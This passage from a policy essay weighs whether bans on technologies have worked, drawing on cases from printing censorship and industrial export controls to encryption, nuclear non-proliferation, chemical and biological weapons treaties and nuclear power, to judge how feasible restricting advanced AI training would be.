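The New York law worked better than the other measures because hosts and guests are strangers who need somewhere to find each other and arrange payment. A host can advertise elsewhere, but few guests will see the ad. Internet providers and power companies had less control over their customers. A VPN costs a few dollars a month, and a miner with a generator or a private deal with a small power station doesn't need the grid. The harder it is for people to do without intermediaries, the better a rule on them works. That difficulty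 can change, as it did when Kazaa made Napster's index unnecessary.

Uber was an equally easy target, and it won mostly through politics. Its passengers and drivers wanted it to stay, and California gave it a law of its own. In New York, hosts had strong opponents because landlords' associations welcomed Local Law 18 and hotels profited from it. Drinkers also won eventually, by getting the Constitution changed. Popular demand therefore threatens a ban by providing both customers for people who break the law and votes for repeal. Chinese miners could sell their coins all over the world but could not vote to repeal the ban, which has survived repeated failures of enforcement.

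A ban on using AI chatbots would run into this kind of demand, because a great many people use them every day and would miss them. But hardly anyone wants to train a frontier model at home, so a rule on training would face a few rich companies and governments. They might resist as Uber did, by lobbying and daring officials to stop them. The miners are a poor guide to whether they could hide their training, because mining can easily be split among small sites that barely communicate, while training needs thousands of chips in constant contact.

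The harms in these four cases were also cumulative, so even a ban that some people evaded could do some good. That might not be true of a ban on AI systems if a single system could cause a disaster.

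## Could governments stop machines, ideas and software from spreading?

Drinkers and bitcoin miners already knew how to do what their governments had banned. Other controls have tried to keep knowledge or equipment from reaching people, and writers who think technology is unstoppable often cite them as failures. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) gives three examples. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing but couldn't hold back Protestantism. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States restricted strong encryption in the 1990s, but its efforts collapsed within five years.

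Barnett and colleagues end the essay with a recruitment notice for their company, Mechanize, which hopes to speed up the automation of work. But their examples are serious, and they accept that governments may be able to delay a technology. The length of the delay therefore matters as much as the eventual failure to stop the technology.

### Printing

Catholic authorities began to regulate the press within a few decades of its invention around 1450. Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2018), in *Freedom of the Press?*, describe a Spanish law of 1502 that required anyone who printed or imported books to have a permit from a bishop. In 1521 Charles V, the Holy Roman Emperor, banned reading or owning Martin Luther's works. From the 1540s, universities, cities, inquisitors and popes issued indexes of forbidden authors and books.

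None of these authorities controlled all of Europe. The Holy Roman Empire had so many local rulers that nobody could supervise all its presses, and the Pope's index applied outside Italy only where local authorities adopted it. When theologians in Paris banned books, some of the trade moved to Lyon and other provincial towns. Librarians in Oxford used the index as a guide to the best Protestant scholarship, according to The New York Review of Books.

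The bans worked better close to the censors. Becker and colleagues compared banned authors with others, before and after each index, in cities within 500 kilometres of where it was published. After the Paris index of 1544, the chance that a city's printers would publish a banned author in a given decade fell by 23% relative to other authors. The effect in France may have been larger, because that area includes parts of England and the Low Countries, where French rules did not apply. Most of the other indexes also reduced the printing of banned authors, though the Portuguese one had no clear effect. In Spain, printers hardly ever published the leading Protestants even before the first Spanish index, probably because the Inquisition was already prosecuting people for it.

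In Venice, one of Europe's largest printing centres, censorship had little effect until the government wanted to enforce it. Comino, Galasso and Graziano (2024), in *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity*, explain that the city's rulers mostly ignored the Pope's requests until 1547. That year Henry VIII of England died and Charles V defeated the German Protestant princes, so Venice was short of allies and needed the Pope's help. Printing changed in 1559, when the Church issued the first index of banned books that officials widely enforced. Printers who had published books before the Church banned them went on to produce about 50% fewer editions, relative to other Venetian printers. About half of this gap came from rivals printing more, so the figure overstates the loss to the whole trade.

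The damage went well beyond Protestant theology. In Venice the steepest decline was in non-religious books, especially literature in Italian. *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (Blasutto and de la Croix, 2023) estimates that the average output of Italian scholars would have been 43% higher without censorship. The paper measures output on a logarithmic scale, so this doesn't mean 43% more books, and the estimate depends on a model of how printers choose between safe and dangerous work. In the model, censors removed only 18% of non-conformist books, but the share of non-conformist authors fell from 52% to 29% over about two centuries because each generation had fewer such books to learn from and printers turned to safer ones. If the model is roughly right, censorship had a large long-run effect even though most forbidden books escaped it.

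Some thinkers avoided the censors by moving. *The unintended consequences of censorship* (Becker, Pino and Vidal Robert, 2022) found that German cities that defied the index were better at attracting notable people. Between 1470 and 1539, the typical published scholar in Italy had a larger body of work than one in Great Britain and Ireland. By 1680–1749, the median was 27 publications in Italy and 137 in Great Britain and Ireland. Italy also became poorer over this period, but Blasutto and de la Croix estimate that censorship reduced scholars' output about four times as much as falling incomes did.

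Censors failed to stop Protestantism in northern Europe, but they made forbidden ideas scarce for generations where rulers enforced the bans. Those places also suffered most of the harm from censorship.

### Industrial machinery

Britain tried to keep its industrial lead by controlling both machines and the people who understood them. Jeremy (1973), in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, counts ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 against machinery exports and the emigration of skilled workers. They covered trades such as textiles, metalworking, glass and pottery, and a 1749 law made it a crime to entice any British manufacturing worker abroad. Parliament allowed skilled workers to leave from 1824 but kept restrictions on machinery until 1843. The oldest of these laws was already over a hundred years old by the early nineteenth century, which is when Barnett and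 colleagues date the export ban.

Foreigners got round the laws by recruiting, spying and smuggling. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes John Holker, a Lancashire Jacobite who spent decades obtaining British tools and workmen for the French government. Witnesses told Parliament in 1824 that French manufacturers or their agents visited British workshops and offered the workers high wages. American states paid rewards to attract British skills. In 1788 Pennsylvania awarded £100 to John Hague, who had built textile machinery there, and a newspaper report of the award helped persuade Samuel Slater to leave Derbyshire. Slater later set up the first successful water-powered cotton-spinning mill in the United States.

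Officials had little chance of catching people like these. In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) found that the policy became increasingly contradictory and hard to enforce. When Samuel Mearbeck reached Boston with his cutlery tools, American customs officers asked how he had left England without swearing a false oath. He replied with a line from a satirical poem that excuses people who take oaths for convenience. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about Jeremy's research, adds that smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery.

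The delay varied by machine. James Hargreaves patented the spinning jenny, which spins many threads at once, in 1770, and an immigrant named Joseph Hague built one in Philadelphia in 1774–75. Richard Arkwright's water frame, a faster spinning machine, dates from 1769, but William Pollard did not apply for an American patent on a version of it until 1790. Pollard's machine seems to have had two pairs of rollers instead of Arkwright's four, which would have seriously limited what it could do. A device that stops a power loom when the shuttle jams received a British patent in 1796 and an American one 18 years later.

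It is hard to say how much of these delays the ban caused. The War of Independence also disrupted trade, and American manufacturers had to compete with imported cloth. Jeremy attributes the timing to market forces, technical difficulties and deliberate efforts to help or hinder the transfer. The ban might have delayed some machines by several years and others hardly at all.

Many British industrialists opposed the ban. Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* says they disliked losing foreign customers and feared the ban would push other countries to develop their own industries. American software companies made a similar complaint in the 1990s.

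### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a number, can read it. For much of the twentieth century, hardly anyone outside governments and armies could use the best methods. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for strangers to communicate securely. Each person makes two linked keys, publishes the one that scrambles messages and keeps secret the one that unscrambles them.

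The US government tried to control encryption in two ways. Until 1996 it classed encryption as a munition and limited the length of the keys in exported products. Each extra binary digit doubles the number of keys that an eavesdropper might have to try. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper Chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but leave a copy of each chip's key with the government, so that police could listen in with a court order. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history by supporters of strong encryption, reports that privacy groups, technical experts and companies attacked the plan at once. The plan failed after the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a flaw in the system in 1994.

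The export rules failed to contain software that anyone could download. Philip Zimmermann gave away an encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). He said he would share it only with other Americans, which was legal, but it quickly spread around the world. US Customs opened an investigation in 1993, and prosecutors announced in 1996 that they would not bring charges, according to Jarvis and Martin in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*. Barnett and colleagues list "prosecuting developers" among the government's measures, but the government never prosecuted Zimmermann, the best-known developer.

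Other programmers took the government to court. Phil Karn asked for permission to export a disk of encryption code from a textbook. Officials refused, although the book itself had already sold more than 1,500 copies overseas. A judge dismissed Karn's case in March 1996. The next month, in a case brought by Daniel Bernstein, a different judge ruled that source code counts as speech under the First Amendment. She later found the licensing rules unconstitutional. The government appealed, but it began to loosen the rules before the courts had settled the question.

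Jarvis and Martin conclude that the government gave up its plans to hold copies of encryption keys mainly because companies argued that the plans would hurt their growth abroad. They rely partly on interviews with about a dozen participants, who were recalling events from 25 years earlier and may have wanted to defend their own roles. But companies had the same complaint about the export limits, and Kehl and colleagues report that experts in the mid-1990s projected billions of dollars in lost business. Foreign customers could already get strong encryption from suppliers in other countries, so the limits cost American companies sales without keeping the technology from those customers. The government relaxed the rules in stages from 1996, and in September 1999 announced the end of nearly all restrictions on exporting retail encryption products.

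The claim that the controls collapsed within five years fits the Clipper Chip better than the export rules, which were in force before 1993 and lasted until the end of the decade. The export rules also affected Americans, because manufacturers who needed one version for home and a weaker one for export often made only the weaker one. Someone with a strong reason to hide could download PGP, but most people used whatever came with their software. The controls probably delayed strong encryption for ordinary users by several years, while doing little to stop a careful criminal or a foreign army. That is close to what Huemer expects of a gun ban. Intelligence agencies would still have gained something, because many of the people they spy on aren't careful.

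### Copying and skill

A smuggled file can spread further than a smuggled gun because everyone who receives it can copy it for others. If each person with the encryption program PGP had passed it to one new person a day, a single copy would have become more than a million in 20 days. Once a program or an open-weight AI model is public, border controls have to stop every copy to keep it from spreading abroad.

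Books were harder to copy. A printer in Lyon needed only one copy of a banned book to produce a new edition, but printing it took paper, type and labour, and someone had to carry the books past inspectors. Venetian officials searched the customs house, shops and storehouses, fined booksellers and burned what they found.

Machines were even harder to transfer, because the knowledge needed to build and run them was partly tacit, meaning people learned it by practice and could not fully write it down. In 1783 a spinning mule, a more advanced machine than the jenny, arrived in Philadelphia from England, but Joseph Hague, who had built the city's first known jenny, could not assemble it. Jeremy concludes that introducing a new technology required a mechanic who already understood it, though later improvements could arrive as drawings or models. Even in 1820, only 820 of the 5,728 spindles in the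 Philadelphia region whose type Jeremy could identify were on mules, while 2,760 were on jennies. Mules cost more and needed spinners who knew how to work them.

The experts who spoke to Parliament in 1824 disagreed about how much of this skill foreigners still lacked. Henry Maudslay and other London engineers thought the French could copy the latest textile machines from drawings in encyclopaedias. Manufacturers from Manchester and Glasgow answered that copying a machine required a full-sized example, not just a model. William Fairbairn, a Manchester millwright, said the French had obtained English machines but failed to get them working. Jeremy thinks Maudslay probably overestimated his foreign rivals, who did not yet have the precision metal-cutting tools he had pioneered.

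Those tools could do some of the work that craftsmen had once done by hand, so a country that acquired them needed fewer British emigrants. Controls on skills and equipment can therefore delay the spread of a technology, but the delay gets shorter as other countries train their own mechanics and make their own tools.

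## Have states given up weapons that would have helped them?

No court can imprison a state the way it can imprison a smuggler who breaks an export ban. A government that gives up a weapon also has to worry that its enemies have kept theirs. Weapons that win wars should therefore be among the hardest technologies to restrain.

### The plan to abolish the bomb

The first attempt at nuclear restraint came before anyone had built a bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard feared that Nazi Germany would make one, and urged his colleagues to keep their nuclear fission research secret. Katja Grace studied his efforts and found that they had limited or ambiguous success at best, according to Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 works that look for lessons about AI in nuclear history.

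In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, offered to give them up on certain conditions. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes a plan for an international authority that would own or run the materials, plants and processes needed to make a bomb anywhere in the world. The plan relied less on inspecting national facilities than on taking them over. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, added that violators would face "immediate and certain" punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto.

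Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban the bomb and only then discuss how to check compliance. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. The Americans were sending their troops home from Europe and thought they needed the bomb to deter the Soviet army, so they would not give it up before the controls were working. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called the American plan a device for preserving the American monopoly. The UN's atomic energy commission adopted the plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. But the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council, and by early 1947 it had failed.

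The Baruch Plan would probably have failed even on fairer terms, though some scholars blame the terms. Hatz cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that rivals will never see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. But Stalin had already begun a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a Wilson Center paper that draws on Stalin's papers, reports that he did agree in November 1946 to propose international inspections, but only after the Americans had attacked the Soviet position for ignoring them. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. The futility argument was right in this case, because a rival state wanted the weapon, had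 the means to build it and would not accept any rule that stopped it.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 required much less. It allowed the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) to keep them, while every other member promised never to acquire any. In return, the five promised to work towards disarmament, and all members gained access to peaceful nuclear technology. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only because the two superpowers could by then destroy each other and neither wanted more countries to have that ability.

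The treaty is enforceable mainly because bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes a large industrial plant. Each member without nuclear weapons must tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then visit the sites, count and weigh the material, take samples, seal the stores and install cameras. They want to notice quickly if enough material for one bomb goes missing. For plutonium, they take that amount to be 8 kilograms.

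Inspections work only at sites the inspectors know about. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had been running a large secret nuclear programme, partly in buildings near ones they had regularly visited. Since 1997 the IAEA has asked countries to accept an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites and test dust for traces of enrichment, but some countries have refused.

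Countries that supply nuclear technology also make it harder for others to build weapons. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on lists of sensitive equipment and sell the most important items only to buyers who accept inspections. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan got round these controls for years. He took centrifuge designs from his job in the Netherlands, bought parts from private firms, and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

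### How many countries built the bomb

In the early 1960s, John F. Kennedy expected nuclear weapons to spread quickly. He forecast this in his October 1960 debate with Richard Nixon (Carnegie Endowment, *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, 2003). At a news conference in March 1963, he said that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had these weapons (transcript, The American Presidency Project).

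| Date | Kennedy's forecast | Countries that had the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1964 | 10, 15 or 20 | 5 |
| 1970 | 10 | 5, or 6 with Israel |
| 1975 | 15 or 20 | 5, or 7 with Israel and India |

Israel has never admitted to having nuclear weapons, and India called its 1974 test a peaceful explosion. In *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counts nine nuclear-armed states, including Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea.

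Kennedy's numbers were wrong, but that doesn't prove the treaty worked. In 1960 he spoke of countries with a nuclear "capacity", which is easier to have than a bomb. In 1963 he was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, so he had a reason to choose alarming figures. He also said the weapons would spread "unless we are successful", and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did agree a partial test ban that summer.

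Countries that started nuclear weapons programs and then stopped are better evidence. Sweden researched a bomb for years before giving up in the 1960s. Taiwan and South Korea, which both faced heavily armed enemies, began secret work and gave it up after the United States threatened to withdraw its support. South Africa, which went furthest, built six bombs, took them apart around 1990, joined the NPT in 1991 and let inspectors check its records. By then Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending, so the bombs had lost much of their purpose. The white government may also not have wanted to leave them to its successors.

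Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited Soviet warheads in 1991 and had sent them all to Russia by 1996. Ukraine had the third-largest stock in the world on its territory, although Moscow still controlled the launch codes. In exchange, Ukraine received money and a Russian promise to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014 and again in 2022. Other governments may well conclude that Ukraine made a mistake.

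North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. When inspectors analysed samples from its nuclear sites in 1992, they found signs that it had made more plutonium than it had declared. It froze its reactor in 1994 in exchange for fuel and a promise of new power stations, but the deal broke down in 2002. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. SIPRI estimates that it has now assembled around 60 warheads and has enough material for at least 30 more. The inspectors had caught it cheating fourteen years before the test, but other countries could only use sanctions, bribes or war to stop it, and none of them wanted a war. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, so they did not violate it by building nuclear weapons.

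### Two readings of the nuclear record

In their essay for Mechanize, Barnett and colleagues treat nuclear weapons as the real test of whether humanity can control technology. They think nuclear power is a poor test because coal and gas can replace it, but nothing can replace a weapon orders of magnitude more powerful than conventional bombs. Many countries built nuclear weapons despite international efforts to limit them. Barnett and colleagues conclude that attempts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.

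Jeffrey Heninger reads the same history differently in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. He calls the evidence on nuclear weapons "mixed". About ten countries have them, far fewer than could, and he says only the United States and France developed them independently. The others had help from allies, spies or suppliers. Advanced research did not move to countries outside the NPT, and Heninger thinks India, Pakistan and North Korea have roughly the capabilities the superpowers had in the 1940s and 1950s. He adds that test bans have probably limited the weapons' power, since the largest nuclear explosion was in 1961. This last point is weak, because accurate missiles made such large bombs unnecessary.

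Heninger is right about most countries. Nine states, less than 5% of the world's total, have nuclear weapons, and Germany and Japan could certainly have built them too. These countries held back partly because American protection gave them a substitute for a bomb of their own, and partly because of the expense. But Taiwan and South Korea show that outside pressure can stop even a frightened government that has already started a weapons program.

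Barnett and colleagues are right about the strongest countries. None of the five permanent members of the Security Council has given up its nuclear weapons. Under the NPT, they have made only a vague promise to disarm. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, bans the weapons for its members and sets out how nuclear-armed states could eliminate theirs, but none of the five has joined it. So the nuclear record is encouraging if the danger of AI grows with the number of countries that have it. It is much less encouraging if the danger comes from the first country to build it, because in their rivalry over AI the United States and China are more like the superpowers of 1946 than like Sweden.

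Heninger argues that it is much easier to prevent an innovation than to stop it spreading, because latecomers can copy designs they know will work. The Soviet Union would still have built a bomb without its spies in the American programme, but it would have taken longer.

### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Three years later both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making and stockpiling these weapons. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

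The Soviet Union was expanding its own biological weapons programme as it signed the 1972 convention. The leading history is *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. In an article on the book, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes the programme as by far the largest and most sophisticated that has ever existed (*The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*). It began in the 1920s. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* reports that a military official, Jacov Fishman, recommended it to army leaders in 1928 after testing anthrax on animals. In 1973, the government set up Biopreparat, an agency that worked on weapons as well as cures and antidotes. According to FAS's *Biological Weapons*, Biopreparat had about forty research and production sites, and the whole programme employed between 25,000 and 32,000 people at its peak.

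The lack of inspections also harmed countries that kept to the convention. American intelligence had spread false stories that the United States was still secretly making biological weapons. Leitenberg and Zilinskas think that Soviet officials believed these stories and increased anthrax production as a result, according to the Bangor Daily News' *book details soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). The Soviet Union had been falsely accusing the Americans of using such weapons since 1949, as Leitenberg (2014) told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Inspectors with access to American laboratories could have shown Moscow that there was no American programme to match.

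Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme long before insiders gave them proof. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and many foreign scientists believed them. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, the agency's first deputy chief, moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed that the programme had been massive and still existed. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted to it the same year and ordered it closed. The encyclopedia article *Soviet biological weapons program* quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas as saying that his decree was "not obeyed."

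The secret therefore lasted about 17 years, even though the programme had tens of thousands of employees. This is a problem for any treaty that relies on trust. The government it was most important to restrain ignored the convention, but the convention may still have had some effect elsewhere. The United States really had stopped, and AI Impacts notes that no country now openly has such a programme.

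### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the inspectors that the biological convention lacks. Members must declare their stocks and destroy them while staff from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical factories, since many weapon ingredients have civilian uses. Russia destroyed the last of its declared stock in 2017 and the United States in 2023, which completed the destruction of more than 70,000 tonnes worldwide. This success has made the convention a model for people who want to restrict AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites it alongside the nuclear inspections in its plan to stop large training runs.

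But Russia may not have declared all its chemical weapons. Less than a year after it finished destroying the ones it had declared, someone poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England with a Novichok nerve agent, of a kind developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it.

Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. It joined to avoid American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries shipped out and destroyed, but inspectors soon found gaps in the declaration. In April 2017 a Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun, killing more than 80 people. OPCW investigators also blamed the Syrian air force for several chlorine attacks. Chlorine is particularly hard to control because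 water treatment plants need it.

Syria's membership still led to the removal of 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. This left the government with far less to use in the rest of the war, and kept the chemicals from the armed groups that overran parts of the country. But the inspectors could not punish Syria, and Russia used its Security Council veto to protect its ally.

### The retreat from arms control

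Several agreements that had limited useful weapons have recently ended or lost members. The most important was New START, a 2010 treaty that restricted the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in over half a century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

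The treaty had been weakening for years. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and stopped sharing data, though both sides said they were still keeping to the limits. Vladimir Putin offered to keep to them for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same, but President Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes Thomas DiNanno, an American official, as saying that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026". China has refused to take part. SIPRI estimates that it has about 620 warheads, and even 1,000 would be only about a quarter of the American or Russian stockpile. Russia replied that any wider treaty should also cover Britain and France.

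The US and Russia agreed in February that they needed arms control talks soon, but in late September the Kremlin's spokesman was still complaining that the talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). SIPRI expects both countries to deploy more weapons in the coming years. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is also under strain. Its members review it every few years, and in May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final statement.

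Five countries that border Russia have left the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, citing the threat from Russia. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa, but Russia, China and the United States never joined. Lithuania's withdrawal took effect on 27 December 2025 and Finland's on 10 January 2026, according to UNN's *Finland officially withdrew from the Ottawa Convention on the Prohibition of Anti-Personnel Mines* (2026). Estonia and Latvia have also left, and Poland followed on 20 February, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports. Finland now plans to make a million mines, according to Newdick's *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (2026). Ukraine says it has "suspended" the treaty until the war ends, though the UN and legal experts say the treaty doesn't allow this.

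About 160 countries remain in the landmine treaty. The five that left did so legally, by giving six months' notice, so their neighbours knew in advance and could respond. The Soviet Union, by contrast, secretly made anthrax weapons after joining the ban on biological weapons. But if countries can leave a ban when they feel threatened, it is least reliable when they most want the weapon.

### Did states give up only what they didn't need?

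A sceptic might say that successful bans cover only weapons of little military use. The history of gas supports this. Gas injured about a million soldiers in the First World War, but fewer than a tenth of them died, and troops with masks could keep fighting. Germs act slowly and may infect the army that releases them. Nixon could give them up with little loss of security because he had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

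However, governments have sometimes thought these weapons useful. The Soviet Union employed 25,000 people to develop biological weapons, so it presumably saw some value in them. In the 1980s Iraq used gas extensively against Iranian troops, many of whom were poorly protected, and Syria later used it against civilians who had no protection. Finland, which has a land border of over 1,300 kilometres with Russia, considers mines useful enough to want them back.

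States have also scrapped weapons that they valued. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700, and each country had sent inspectors to check on the other. The agreement lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile. Both countries could still hit the same targets from submarines and aircraft, which limited what they lost by giving up the missiles.

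States have given up useful weapons when they had a substitute, a powerful protector or no pressing enemy. South Africa gave up even its nuclear weapons once its enemies were leaving. The sceptic's claim is therefore too strong, but it is true that no great power has yet given up a weapon it considered decisive while a rival kept it. Many people in Washington and Beijing now describe advanced AI as a decisive technology.

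## Which valuable civil technologies were slowed or stopped?

Some of the civil technologies that countries have held back would have been worth billions of dollars a year. Jeffrey Heninger, who took the more hopeful view of the nuclear weapons record, studied three of them for AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*: nuclear power, solar geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. The project looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would mostly fall on others.

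### Nuclear power

Countries have treated nuclear power differently. France built reactors quickly after the 1973 oil crisis, without a public or parliamentary debate, and they came to supply about 70% of its electricity. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy had shut all four of its plants by 1990. A later government planned new ones, but 94% of voters rejected them in 2011. Germany decided to phase out its reactors that same year, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, and closed the last of them in April 2023.

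AI Impacts' case study on nuclear power, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), describes how new plants in the United States became too expensive to build, although the country never banned nuclear power. Local protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California in the early 1960s, and similar campaigns grew into national organisations. These groups could not persuade the country to abandon nuclear power, even after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. But federal regulators kept adding safety requirements, sometimes to plants already under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Only two reactors begun after 1978, both in Georgia, have come into operation. AI Impacts can't tell whether activists intended this result or whether regulators had no incentive to get plants built.

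To estimate the losses from this restraint, AI Impacts supposes that lighter regulation would have made nuclear power $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal. The United States generates about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year. If 20% of that switched from coal to nuclear, the country would save $16 billion a year (800 million megawatt-hours × $20), and cleaner air would prevent about 20,000 early deaths. The comparison with coal favors nuclear power, though. By 2022 coal supplied only 20% of American electricity, down from 45% in 2010, while natural gas had risen from 24% to 40%. By the same method, replacing gas with nuclear power would save hardly any money and about 2,000 lives a year, though it would also avoid some $20 billion a year in climate damage.

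The German figures are firmer because they concern plants that already existed. AI Impacts cites an estimate by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha that closing half of Germany's reactors added $1.6 billion a year to operating costs and $1.8 billion to climate damage, and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. In return, Germany gained about $0.2 billion a year from having less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents.

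So these countries gave up something valuable, and their decision served a purpose even though other countries had reactors. Italy has long imported electricity from France, much of it nuclear, but Italians who feared an accident at a plant near their homes still got what they voted for.

### How restraint slowed learning

Restricting a technology can also keep it from improving. Manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make something as they make more of it. Engineers often describe this with the formula

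C = a·Qᵇ

where C is the cost of one unit, Q is the total amount built so far, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2ᵇ, so the "learning rate", the share by which cost falls with each doubling, is 1 − 2ᵇ.

Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, calculated how reactor construction costs in seven countries changed each time the world's total nuclear capacity doubled. American costs at first fell by 23% per doubling, but from about 1970 they rose by 94% per doubling. French costs fell by 34% per doubling and then rose by 28%. South Korea, which started building in 1972, was the exception, and its costs fell by 33% per doubling.

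Korzekwa attributes the reversal to regulation and public opposition, which raised costs directly. Companies also built fewer plants and tried fewer small experimental designs, so engineers learned less about building reactors cheaply and safely. High costs then discouraged further orders. This is plausible for the United States, but it can't be the whole explanation, because costs also rose in France, where engineers kept building reactors and gaining experience. Lang does not investigate the causes. In notes to the published version, *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates; Disruption and Global Benefits Forgone*, he adds that American coal plants also became more expensive after the late 1960s, though their cost less than doubled while reactor costs rose about sevenfold.

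Lang also estimates that if the early trends had continued until 2015, reactors would have cost about a tenth as much as they do, and replacing coal and gas with nuclear power would have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths. It is hard to believe that the cost trend could have lasted so long, because it implies a cost of $349 per kilowatt of capacity for an American reactor, half the lowest price that AI Impacts gives for a gas-fired plant. Restraint probably made nuclear power more expensive in the long run, but nobody knows by how much.

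### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. The most discussed method is spraying fine particles into the stratosphere. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), the companion study on geoengineering, puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the benefit to the world at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Solar geoengineering would also have side effects, possibly including shifts in rainfall. A large country could afford to do it alone, but none has tried.

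No general ban prevents geoengineering. The restraint began among scientists, who long treated the subject as taboo and published only one or two papers on it a year. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for research on the ozone layer, published a paper that took the idea seriously. By 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 papers a year. But AI Impacts reports that most climate scientists still oppose geoengineering, and government agencies that follow their advice rarely fund research on it.

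Outdoor experiments have had even less success. British researchers announced one called SPICE in September 2011, postponed it within two weeks and cancelled it the following April. In 2021 a Harvard team planned to test the equipment for another, SCoPEx, in northern Sweden without releasing any particles. Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents indigenous people, demanded that the team call it off, and the project's advisory committee soon put the test on hold. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

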